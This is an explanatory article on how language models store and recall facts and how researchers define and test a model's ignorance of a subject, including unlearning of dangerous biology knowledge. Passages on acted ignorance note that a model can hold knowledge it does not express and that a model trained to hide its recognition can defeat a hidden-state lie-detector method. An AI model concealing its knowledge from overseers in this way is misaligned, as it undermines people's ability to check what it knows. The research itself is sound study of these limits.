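# Ignorance in language models: how a model comes to lack knowledge of a subject, what the gap looks like inside, and whether it can be made to last

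## How a language model stores and recalls facts

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next word is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are each built on one. The network learns from text full of statements about the world, so it can complete many of them correctly. For example, given "LeBron James plays the sport of", it produces "basketball" without consulting any outside source. On other subjects it produces an error, a guess, or a statement that it has no answer. The training text may never have contained the fact, or later training may have erased it. The network may also store the fact but fail to retrieve it for a particular question, or a developer may have trained the model to withhold it.

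These cases can look the same from outside, but they differ in what happens inside the network. The difference matters to anyone who wants a model to permanently lack some body of knowledge, such as dangerous biology, the usual example. Telling the cases apart requires some understanding of how a model answers when it has the fact.

### From text to prediction

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 entries in OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019). "LeBron" might become two tokens and "James" a third. The model then looks up each token in a table to get a vector, which is a list of numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

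Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions: a layer contains many attention heads, and each head computes how much weight to give every earlier token, then copies across a weighted mixture of what it finds there. The feed-forward block, which the literature also calls an MLP, works on each position separately. Both parts add their output to what was already there. For one token at layer l,

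h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where h is the hidden state, a the attention output and m the feed-forward output. After the last layer the model multiplies the hidden state of the final token by an output matrix. This gives every vocabulary entry a score, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

In these models, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. In "LeBron James plays the sport of", the network has no access to "plays the sport of" when it processes "James", so whatever it computes about LeBron James at that position can't depend on the question that follows.

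A model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, are set during training. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model predicts each token of a very large corpus from the tokens before it. The next-token loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If that token is "basketball" and the model gave it a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6; at 0.9 it is 0.1. An optimiser shifts the weights slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Nothing in the procedure marks a token as a fact, so the loss is calculated the same way for "basketball" as for a comma. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, and developers use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests.

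A model's weights stay fixed from one question to the next, but it computes new hidden states each time. It therefore stores facts learned in training in its weights, and holds a fact that the user pastes into the prompt only in the hidden states of that conversation.

### Feed-forward blocks as memories

Which weights hold the facts? The most influential answer comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Feed-forward blocks contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, and their formula, leaving out minor terms, is

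FF(x) = Σ f(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the incoming hidden state. Each kᵢ is a key, a vector that the block compares with x, and f is a non-linear function that sets negative matches to zero. Each vᵢ is a value, a vector that the block adds to the output in proportion to how well its key matches x. The block is thus a soft lookup table, with patterns as its keys and additions to the output as its values.

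The researchers tested this interpretation on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys and retrieved the 25 training passages that activated each one most. Graduate students looked for patterns in each key's passages and found at least one for every key. In the lower layers, the passages tended to share a last word, while in the upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television shows. The values were harder to interpret. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the next word in the passage that most activated its key only up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

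The table's rows work in combination, rather than each holding one fact. A typical input activated hundreds of keys in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the block's combined output favoured a word that none of its individual values ranked first. The experiment tested patterns and next words in general, not facts about named people. To study those facts, researchers needed ways to inspect a model while it was producing an answer.

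### Instruments for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's hidden states, such as which sport a named athlete plays. If the probe succeeds on athletes who weren't in its training data, the hidden states contain the information, but the model may not use it. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) gives this limit as the reason the field turned towards interventions. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is missing, since it may be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot read. A probe with enough capacity and training examples could memorise the athletes' sports itself, leading researchers to credit the model with knowledge that only the probe has.

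The logit lens applies the model's own output matrix to a hidden state from a middle layer, as if that layer were the last, and lists the words that score highest. It needs no training. At the end of the name "Joe Montana", in layer 22 of the 28-layer model GPT-J, the list includes "NFL", "quarterback" and "football". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* and warn that the method is approximate, especially in early layers. A word missing from the list may still be present in the hidden state in some other form.

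A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions. When the texts that activate a direction have something recognisable in common, researchers call the direction a feature and name it after what the texts share. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, used the method on Google's Gemma 2 models and found features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones. But a feature's name is a human interpretation, and a feature that activates on a subject may not affect the answer. A missing feature also does not prove that the model lacks the knowledge, because, as Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, the dictionary is not guaranteed to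 contain the concept one is looking for.

Activation patching tests which parts of a model cause its answer. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran a model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". The first run was normal. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors of the subject's name, which usually ruined the answer. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state from the first run. How much the probability of "Seattle" rises from the second run to the third measures how much that hidden state contributes to the answer. Ablation is the reverse experiment, in which the researcher deletes a component's output, or replaces it with an average, and sees what the model can no longer do.

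Patching shows where information passes through a model, but it is a poor guide to which weights one would have to change to edit a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and then tried to overwrite them at various layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that to only 94.8%. This suggests that tracing may also be of little help in removing a fact.

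In steering, researchers add a chosen direction to the hidden state while the model runs and observe how the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues used their unfamiliar-name feature to make a chat model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. This shows that the direction can alter the answer, but it is weaker evidence of what the direction does in ordinary use, because the added vector was about twice as long as the hidden state. The team also tried random directions of equal strength, which are the usual control.

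### "LeBron James plays the sport of"

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied almost exactly this prompt. The team used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model assigned the correct sport a probability above 50%.

The network first has to combine the parts of the name. "James" alone doesn't identify a person, so attention in the first two layers copies the earlier name tokens to the last one. For two-token names, the team could replace this step with little more than the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, with a modest loss of accuracy. A linear readout still recovers the sport poorly at this point, because the hidden state contains the parts of the name but very little information about the person.

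The lookup happens next, in the feed-forward blocks of layers 2 to 6. By layer 6, a linear readout at the last name token gave the right sport about 90% of the time. Removing attention from layer 2 onwards did little harm, so the feed-forward blocks do the lookup almost alone. Mentioning sport in the prompt also made little difference, which is consistent with the network retrieving a name's attributes regardless of the question. Geva and colleagues saw the same enrichment in the largest GPT-2. They used the logit lens to find the 50 top-ranked words at the end of a subject's name, and the share related to the subject rose to nearly half in the later layers. Deleting ten consecutive early feed-forward blocks cut that share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for deleting attention.

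By this point the model has formed the answer and still has to read it out. At the final token, "of", it has to extract "basketball" from a hidden state that also holds other information about LeBron James, and it does this mostly through attention. When Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Information from the words that express the relation ("plays the sport of") had arrived a few layers earlier. In 68% of prompts, the final answer was already the top word in the output of some attention layer, although it ranked only about thousandth on average in the subject's own hidden state. In Pythia, a single attention head in layer 16 did much of the readout. When DeepMind's team replaced everything from that layer on with a fixed three-way readout derived from this head's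 weights, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

The answer in this last step is a sum of contributions, so "fetching" is a slightly misleading word for it. *Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) sorts the heads of the same Pythia model by where they take their information. Some use the subject and raise the scores of its attributes, relevant or not, so one raises "basketball" even on a prompt about Michael Jordan's country. Others use only the relation, and on a prompt about someone's sport they favour sports in general, including tennis and golf. Some heads do both, and feed-forward blocks also favour words of the right kind. Each contribution may be too weak alone, but they all favour "basketball", so it gets the highest total. If the subject's contribution were missing, the relation's would still favour some sport, which could plausibly lead to a confident wrong answer.

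### How firm the picture is

The outline has held up in several model families. Meng and colleagues had already found, over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, that feed-forward output at the last token of the subject mattered far more than attention output there. At its peak, restoring feed-forward output raised the probability of the right answer by 6.6 percentage points, while restoring attention output raised it by 1.6. Ferrando and colleagues found a circuit like Pythia's in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2.

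How attention and feed-forward layers divide the work is less settled. Choe and colleagues compared 17 models and found that attention in early layers contributes heavily in Alibaba's Qwen family and in DeepSeek models built on it, but their methods did not fully agree. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, freezing the most important attention layer in its corrupted state removed only 8% of the measured effect, compared with 84% for the feed-forward layer. Deleting early attention outright, however, did serious damage. The safest conclusion is that both parts matter in Qwen.

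The idea that each fact is stored in one place has held up worst. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) searched for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer, using 2,000 facts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. The lookup finished early, around layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen, but it nearly always needed several layers, often not consecutive ones. For about 80% of the facts, a second, deeper set of layers could do the same job. It is unknown whether a model ever uses this second set when nobody is interfering with it. If it does, disabling the first set would not remove the fact.

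Large models increasingly split each feed-forward block into many "experts" and use only a few per token. Where these models recall facts also varies from model to model. Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, found that one expert accounted for about half of a key layer's effect in a Qwen model, whereas in Mixtral only the pair of experts acting together stood out.

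All these experiments used open-weight models, most with under ten billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026. They mostly used short prompts with one-word answers. They also started from facts that the model gets right, so they don't show what happens when recall fails.

### Two test beds

Experiments on removing knowledge need a subject whose presence or absence is easy to check. TOFU contains 4,000 questions and answers, 20 for each of 200 invented authors, so no model can have learned about these authors in pretraining. Researchers fine-tune a model on the whole set, try to make it forget some of the authors, and compare the result with a model never trained on those authors. This comparison is unusually clean, but the facts come from a brief fine-tuning run and may be stored less deeply than facts that appeared thousands of times in pretraining.

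WMDP-Bio is a set of 1,273 multiple-choice biology questions that tests knowledge real models pick up from real text. Its makers chose the questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and left out the dangerous details. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so researchers treat a score near that level as a sign of ignorance. However, a model can sometimes score above 25% by eliminating options without knowing the subject, and a model that has learned to avoid the topic can score 25% while still having the knowledge.

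### Where an answer can fail

On its way from the training text to the output, "basketball" can go missing at several points:

- The training text never linked LeBron James to basketball, or did so too rarely for the weights to retain it.
- The weights once held the link, and later training overwrote it.
- The network fails to assemble the name into something that the feed-forward blocks match, perhaps because of an unusual spelling.
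- The attribute is present at "James", but the attention heads that should carry it to the final token do not pick it up.
- "Basketball" reaches the final token and loses there, either to a stronger push towards another word or to a refusal that fine-tuning put in place.

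## What it means for a model to be ignorant of a subject

A model is ignorant of a subject when its weights lack what it needs to answer questions on that subject without being given the information in the prompt. For example, a model that never learned which sport LeBron James plays is ignorant of that fact. Some failures on this list are not ignorance, such as when a model has stored the sport but its attention heads fail to pick it up.

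Researchers cannot read a model's ignorance of a subject directly from its weights, and they have not agreed on a test for it. A behavioural definition is based on the model's answers, and an internal definition on whether its hidden states separate true answers from false ones. A counterfactual definition compares the model with one trained without the relevant data. A dispositional definition is based on how quickly the model learns the subject. None of these definitions requires the model to abstain, which means declining to answer because it lacks the knowledge.

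### Counting right answers

The simplest test is to put a question to the model many times and count the right answers. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues did this with Google's PaLM 2-S and questions built from the public database Wikidata. They put each question in ten prompts, each with different sample questions in front. From each prompt they took the model's top answer, and then 16 more answers at a temperature of 0.5. (Temperature sets how often sampling strays from the likeliest word. At 0 it never does.)

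A fact is highly known if all ten top answers are right, maybe known if only some are, and weakly known if none are but at least one of the other 160 answers is. If all 170 are wrong, the fact is unknown. By this count, 36% of the questions were unknown and 24% were highly known. The "unknown" label held up fairly well. When the team fine-tuned the model on various sets of other facts, no version got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) still uses the same four levels.

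Behavioural tests can give very different estimates of how much the same model doesn't know. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. In the easier test, the model saw the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had to supply the fact. In the harder test, it answered four questions without the passage. Two were direct, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two were reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 passed the easier test on 95–98% of the facts, but failed the harder one on a quarter to a third of them when they answered without reasoning first.

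### Answers a model ranks first and never gives

The internal definition starts from the thought that a model may favour the right answer somewhere inside without producing it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made this precise. For one question, take every right answer a (including different wordings) and every plausible wrong answer b, and let S be any score computed from the model. Then

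K = (number of pairs with S(a) > S(b)) / (number of all pairs)

K is 1 when every right answer ranks above every wrong one, which the team calls perfect knowledge, and about 0.5 when the ranking is random. By this definition, a model is ignorant of a fact if no score computed from the model ranks the answers better than chance.

Some scores use only what an outside user could observe, such as the probability that the model generates an answer, or the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. Other scores use the hidden states. If a hidden-state score gives a higher K than every observable score, the model has hidden knowledge, meaning knowledge it holds internally but rarely or never expresses in its answers.

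The team tested three open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, whose answers are hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers per question from each model, and another language model marked the answers right or wrong. For 64% of questions, the samples did not include the reference answer, so the team added it. The hidden-state score came from a linear probe trained on separate questions.

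The probe beat the best observable score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of all questions, the model never produced the right answer, yet the probe ranked it above every wrong one. The figure was 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

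One of the questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a Volvo bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probe score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
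| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs, and K is the fraction of pairs in which the right answer ranks higher. By generation probability, "Volvo" ranks above three of the wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. By the probe's scores, both right answers rank above all four wrong ones, so K is 8/8.

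The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the 1,000 samples. The 2024 scheme counts only exact matches, so this fact is unknown under that scheme, while under the internal definition Gemma knows it perfectly. A more lenient grader would accept "Volvo", which did appear, and would class the fact as weakly known. Even with that grader, the 2024 procedure would probably have missed "Volvo", because it samples at a temperature of 0.5 instead of 1. Halving the temperature squares the odds between two words, so "Volvo" goes from about 63 times less likely than "BMW" to about 4,000 times less likely. If each name is treated as a single word, the procedure's 160 samples would include "Volvo" only about 4% of the time.

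The 9% figure may be somewhat too high. In the probe's training data, the right answers were the model's own top answers, while the wrong ones were sampled at a temperature of 2, which produces odder text. In the never-generated cases, the right answer came from a database and the competing answers came from the model. If the probe had partly learned to score clean, standard names higher, its results would overstate how well it identifies right answers. This explains the Volvo case less well, since the sampled answer "Volvo" also outranks "BMW" there.

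### Comparing with a model that never had the data

The counterfactual definition divides the training data into a forget set, whose influence should be absent, and a retain set, whose influence should stay. A model is ignorant of the subject if it behaves like a retain-only model, which is trained without the forget set. This definition doesn't require a search for a stored fact.

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether facts learned in English carry over into Persian. They continued pretraining a small English model (572 million parameters) on about 60 billion tokens of Persian, after removing 500 facts from the Persian text in various ways. Each test question had five possible answers, so guessing would score 20%. The model trained on the full Persian text scored 46.6%. When the team deleted every sentence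 that mentioned both the subject of a fact and its answer, the score fell only to 40.0%, probably because a passage can state a fact across several sentences. Deleting every sentence that named the subject lowered the score to 32.4%, while deleting a similar amount of unrelated text gave 47.2%.

"Trained without the data" can thus mean several things, depending on how much text one counts as being about the fact. A model can also be ignorant without scoring at chance. Even the original English model, with no Persian training, scored 26.0% in Persian. The right comparison is with the retain-only model's score. For the largest models, this comparison is mostly hypothetical, since few people can afford to train a second one.

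The dispositional definition is stricter. Under it, a model is ignorant of a subject only if it learns the subject no faster than a model that was never trained on it. The measure is the amount of fine-tuning needed to reach a stated level. By the same standard, a person who once spoke Norwegian is usually not ignorant of it, even if they can't hold a conversation today, because they will relearn it faster than a beginner learns it. This definition is useful when the concern is that someone will retrain a released model to bring dangerous knowledge back.

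Some evidence suggests that learning speed reflects earlier knowledge. When Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned PaLM 2-S on a mixture of known and unknown facts, the model had learned most of the known facts but only a small fraction of the unknown ones by the time its overall accuracy peaked. But the experiment compared different facts in one model, and the unknown facts may have been harder to learn. A proper test would teach the same facts to two models, only one of which already knew them.

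### Five hard cases

The definitions differ most clearly when a model answers correctly without knowledge of the subject, or incorrectly despite having it. Most of the verdicts in the last column are inferences from the definition, because the experiments behind these cases did not measure relearning.

| Case | Behavioural | Internal | Counterfactual | Dispositional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lucky guess | Knows | Usually ignorant | Ignorant | Ignorant |
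| A multiple-choice answer reached by elimination | Knows | Depends on the options | Ignorant | Ignorant |
| A fact known in one language only | Depends on the language of the question | Probably depends on it too | Knows | Probably knows |
| A model playing a character who does not know | Ignorant, if the act holds | Knows | Knows, once out of character | Knows |
| A fact recalled only after long reasoning | Depends on whether reasoning is on | Often knows | Knows, unless the retain-only model can work it out too | Probably knows |

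Philosophers tend to agree that a lucky guess isn't knowledge, but they give different reasons. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) applies five philosophical accounts of knowledge to language models. Crispin Sartwell's account excludes a guess because it is not a belief, and Robert Nozick's because nothing justifies it. The 2024 scheme for grading facts doesn't exclude guesses, since one right answer in 170 makes a fact weakly known. In one of its examples, PaLM was asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does. It answered film director, actor and musician before it reached the right answer, journalist, which looks a lot like running through common professions. *Inside-Out* left out questions about professions partly because they can be guessed this way. The internal definition handles guesses better, because there is no particular reason for a guessed answer to rank above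 all its rivals.

A model can sometimes pick the right option on a multiple-choice test by eliminating bad ones, without knowing the subject. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge where guessing gives 25%, and 83% on a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question. A score above chance on WMDP-Bio may therefore not show knowledge of the subject either. But a right choice can also come from real recognition. Calderon and colleagues found that most models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list. Comparison with a retain-only model helps to separate recognition from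 elimination, since a retain-only model can eliminate bad options as well as any other model.

A model can know a fact in one language and fail to give it in another, so a test in English alone can mistake such knowledge for ignorance. Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) compared 12 language editions of Wikipedia for *ECLeKTic*, and only the German one had an article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German. They wrote 384 questions about facts of this kind and translated each into the other 11 languages. When the best models of early 2025 answered a question correctly in its original language, they also answered it correctly in another language about two-thirds of the time. Naming the original language in the prompt, without giving the fact, raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 62% to 70%, so in some cases the model had the fact but had failed to retrieve it. Newer models still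 have this problem. *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026) reports that giving them the key name in its original language helped only slightly, by 2.1 percentage points when the two languages used different scripts. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports more success from having models approach a question through other languages, which recovered facts they could not retrieve directly.

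A prompt can instruct a model to play a character who does not know something. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) wrote scenes that hide a fact from one character. In one scene, two mechanics discuss in Spanish where a mirror is hidden, within earshot of a character who doesn't know the language. A companion then asks the character what the mechanics said. Zhang paired each scene with a version that had a different object and place, and subtracted mentions of that version's details to correct for guessing. Across 11 open-weight models, the corrected rate at which characters revealed speech they could not understand was 67 percentage points, and the rate for speech they could not hear was 72. Most of the models could correctly state what the character had perceived. Five of six proprietary models rarely revealed the hidden fact, including GPT-6 Sol, whose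 rate was at or below 1 point. But a low rate could be fragile. In one test, changing only the layout of the scene data raised Gemma-4-31B's rate from 0 to 62 points.

Zhang's hidden facts were in the prompt, so the experiment measures how well a model withholds information and involves no gap in the weights. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) tested facts stored in the weights by telling eight models to give multiple-choice answers they knew were wrong. Dingeto then scored each option by its hidden state, using a direction that separated right from wrong options on questions the model could answer. The right option scored highest 70–87% of the time, compared with 28–40% for questions the model could not answer.

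Acted ignorance is a form of shallow ignorance, in which the knowledge is still in the weights but something blocks its expression. In deep ignorance, the weights contain neither the knowledge nor the machinery for producing it. Dingeto's method cannot always distinguish the two. After unlearning, which changes a trained model to behave as if it had never learned the material, recognition fell to the level found for questions whose answers the model never knew. But Dingeto accepts that light fine-tuning can restore some of that knowledge, so a model may pass the internal test for ignorance and fail the dispositional one. A model trained to hide its recognition can also defeat the method.

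Many current models can write out their reasoning before they answer, which helps even with questions that need no reasoning. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of hard factual questions still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%, apparently because the extra tokens gave the network more computation. Real reasoning helped more, largely by bringing up related facts. The model kept most of the benefit with reasoning switched off when it was given a short list of the facts it had recalled, excluding any that revealed the answer.

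This suggests that the answers were already in the weights, and Calderon and colleagues found the same pattern. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models could complete in the original passage but not recall directly, and at most 20% of those they could not complete even there. The models may have inferred some of that 20% from other facts, which a retain-only model might also be able to do. A behavioural test without reasoning will overstate ignorance, and a test with reasoning may do so too, since *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) shows that models don't reason their best about facts until they have been trained to.

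### Not knowing the answer and not grasping the topic

All five cases concern a question that the model can at least make sense of. Someone who has never heard of a subject is worse off than that. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, build this difference into a formal logic. In the standard treatment, an agent is ignorant whether a claim is true if the claim holds in some of the situations the agent cannot rule out and fails in others. Kubyshkina and Petrolo add a second way to be ignorant. Let t(φ) be the topic of a claim φ, and K the sum of all topics the agent grasps. (This K has nothing to do with the score in *Inside-Out*.) The agent is ignorant whether φ if

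- t(φ) is not part of K, or
- φ is true in some situations open to the agent and false in others.

The topic of a compound claim combines the topics of its parts, so one part outside K puts the whole claim outside K. Their example is William III of England, who knew that England could avoid a war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. He could not have grasped the claim "England can avoid a war with France, and it either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war." Yet this claim is logically equivalent to the one he knew, because the added part is always true.

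The pair also describe disbelieving ignorance, in which an agent believes a true claim is false. Gemma's confident answer of "BMW" looks like an example if we see only its output, although its hidden states favour Volvo.

Most of the unknown facts in these experiments seem to be cases of not knowing whether. When asked where Benedict is, PaLM gave Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas. The correct answer is Hubbard County, but the wrong answers are all places, so the model had identified the kind of answer required. A model that lacks a whole subject should sometimes be like William instead, with no usable representation of the subject's special terms.

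A model that lacks a subject would probably still understand some questions about it. Subjects share much of their vocabulary with their neighbours, so a model with no virology but plenty of general biology would grasp parts of most virology questions. A model can also produce an answer of the right kind from grammar alone, just as William could have agreed that England either can or cannot avoid a nuclear war without any idea of what one is. The model would probably not grasp terms that only the missing subject uses, but would understand questions in shared vocabulary without knowing the answers. This is a prediction, since none of the experiments described here removed a whole subject and then tested what the model could grasp.

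A multiple-choice score would not show whether a model lacks one fact or the whole topic, because the model would guess in either case. Free answers are more informative, since a wrong answer of the right kind suggests some grasp of the topic. A model that lacks only the fact should also learn it faster. It may need only a few statements of the fact, which would be of little use to a model that hasn't yet learned the topic's terms.

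### From single facts to a subject

A subject includes facts, a vocabulary, connections between the facts, and methods for getting from a problem to a solution. On some philosophical accounts, knowing even one fact depends on its connections to others. Fierro and colleagues ask whether a model can know that Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it doesn't know that he lives in Miami. On the strictest account, knowing a claim requires believing everything that follows from it, which no person manages either. A looser account, drawn from J. L. Austin, requires believing only the relevant consequences, and only with reasonable probability. *Inside-Out* and the 2024 scheme both test facts one at a time, so they don't measure these connections.

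*Thinking to Recall* found that recalling related facts helps a model reach an answer. Leaving related facts in place may therefore help the model recall a partly lost fact, and removing them may make the remaining facts harder to use. The amount of text deleted also grows quickly as removal broadens. For their 500 facts, Oji and colleagues cut 0.6% of the Persian text when they deleted sentences containing both the subject and the answer, but 8.5% when they deleted every sentence that named one of the 437 subjects. A field such as virology has far more than 437 things to name, and much of the text that names them is also about something else.

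A model can also know a field's general techniques without knowing its facts. Such a model might miss every question on a list of facts but give expert help to a user who supplied them. Another model might recite some of the facts but be unable to use them. For dangerous subjects, the model with the techniques is probably the greater worry. A multiple-choice test such as WMDP-Bio samples a subject at separate points, so a score near 25% is weak evidence about whether the model knows the vocabulary and methods that connect them.

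## How gaps in knowledge arise during training

Most gaps in a model's knowledge are accidental, although a developer can create one on purpose by deleting a subject from the training text. Every model lacks a vast number of facts that nobody tried to withhold. Some never appeared in the text, while others appeared too rarely, or before the network had the circuits to learn them. Later training overwrites some facts the model had learned, and in a small model, other text can use up the capacity needed to store them. The cause of a gap affects how much of a fact remains in the weights, and therefore how deep the ignorance is.

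### Absent and rare facts

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested how removing relevant documents from the training data affects what a model knows. They counted a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web pages. Then they picked quiz questions with different numbers of relevant documents, deleted all those documents (about 30% of the collection), and trained a second model on the rest. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had only a few, which suggests that having a few relevant documents was hardly better than having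 none.

Models trained on complete corpora show the same dependence. BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022, correctly answered about 25% of questions that had around ten relevant documents in its training data, and over 55% of those that had 10,000. People who could read the source text did best on the rare questions, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the model's lower accuracy on them. The document counts overstate how often each fact appeared in training. Only a third of 300 documents checked by hand contained enough to answer the question, so ten "relevant" documents may state the fact about three times.

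Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, found that rarity still matters in much larger models. They asked each of 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and checked automatically whether the references existed and were relevant. The topics ranged from climate change, with about 1.2 million papers, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, with 32. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 out of 1 on the first and 0.43 on the second. For 16 models that use all their weights on every token, the team fitted the formula

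score = σ(1.48 log₁₀P + 0.46 log₁₀S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of papers on the topic, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The formula gives a 405-billion-parameter model about 0.81 on climate change and 0.35 on rural dropout. An 8-billion-parameter model gets 0.26 and 0.04.

By the same formula, making a model ten times larger helps as much as multiplying the literature on a topic by about 1,600. That comparison is loose, because extra papers add new facts to learn as well as repeating old ones. The fit also leaves 40% of the variation unexplained, and it is only a correlation. Citation counts come closer to measuring how often a particular paper came up in a model's training data, and they show the same pattern. The papers that the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median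 of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

A model that has learned almost none of the literature still produces the right kind of answer. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model gave nine references on political science, and eight were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different publication years.

### Gains that fade

Rare facts are hard to learn partly because a model keeps only some of what it gains from each encounter. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed this in OLMo, an open model whose developers released intermediate versions and the order of its training data. They had GPT-4 write 120 passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars, and added them to OLMo's pretraining data. They inserted some passages once and others ten times,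 100 training steps apart, with the repeats either word for word or paraphrased. After each step they measured the log probability that the model assigned to the key phrase in a set of test sentences.

Each encounter raised the log probability, and then part of the gain faded. When the model kept seeing the passages, the gains exceeded the losses and the log probability rose overall. The first encounter added the most, and later ones added roughly equal amounts.

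A simple calculation shows how much depends on the fading. Suppose each encounter adds 0.5 to the log probability of the right answer, and a fraction r of the accumulated total survives until the next encounter. The level just after the nth encounter is then

L(n) = r · L(n−1) + 0.5

and it settles at 0.5/(1−r), where each new gain only replaces what has faded since the last one. For r = 0.9 that level is 5, and for r = 0.5 it is 1. In natural logarithms, a rise of 5 multiplies a small probability by about 150, while a rise of 1 multiplies it by less than 3. An answer that starts at one chance in a thousand would end up near 15% in the first case and below 0.3% in the second. More repetition at the same spacing would not rescue the second fact, which is within 0.1% of its ceiling after ten encounters.

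This is a simplification, because the fading that Chang and colleagues measured does not remove a fixed fraction per interval. It follows the logarithm of time:

R(t₂) ≈ R(t₁) − a · log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

Here R is the share of the gain that remains t steps after its peak, and a was about 0.2 to 0.25 for most tests of the 7-billion-parameter model. The model loses a fifth to a quarter of the original gain between 10 and 100 steps after the peak, and the same amount again between 100 and 1,000 steps. So r shrinks as the encounters get further apart.

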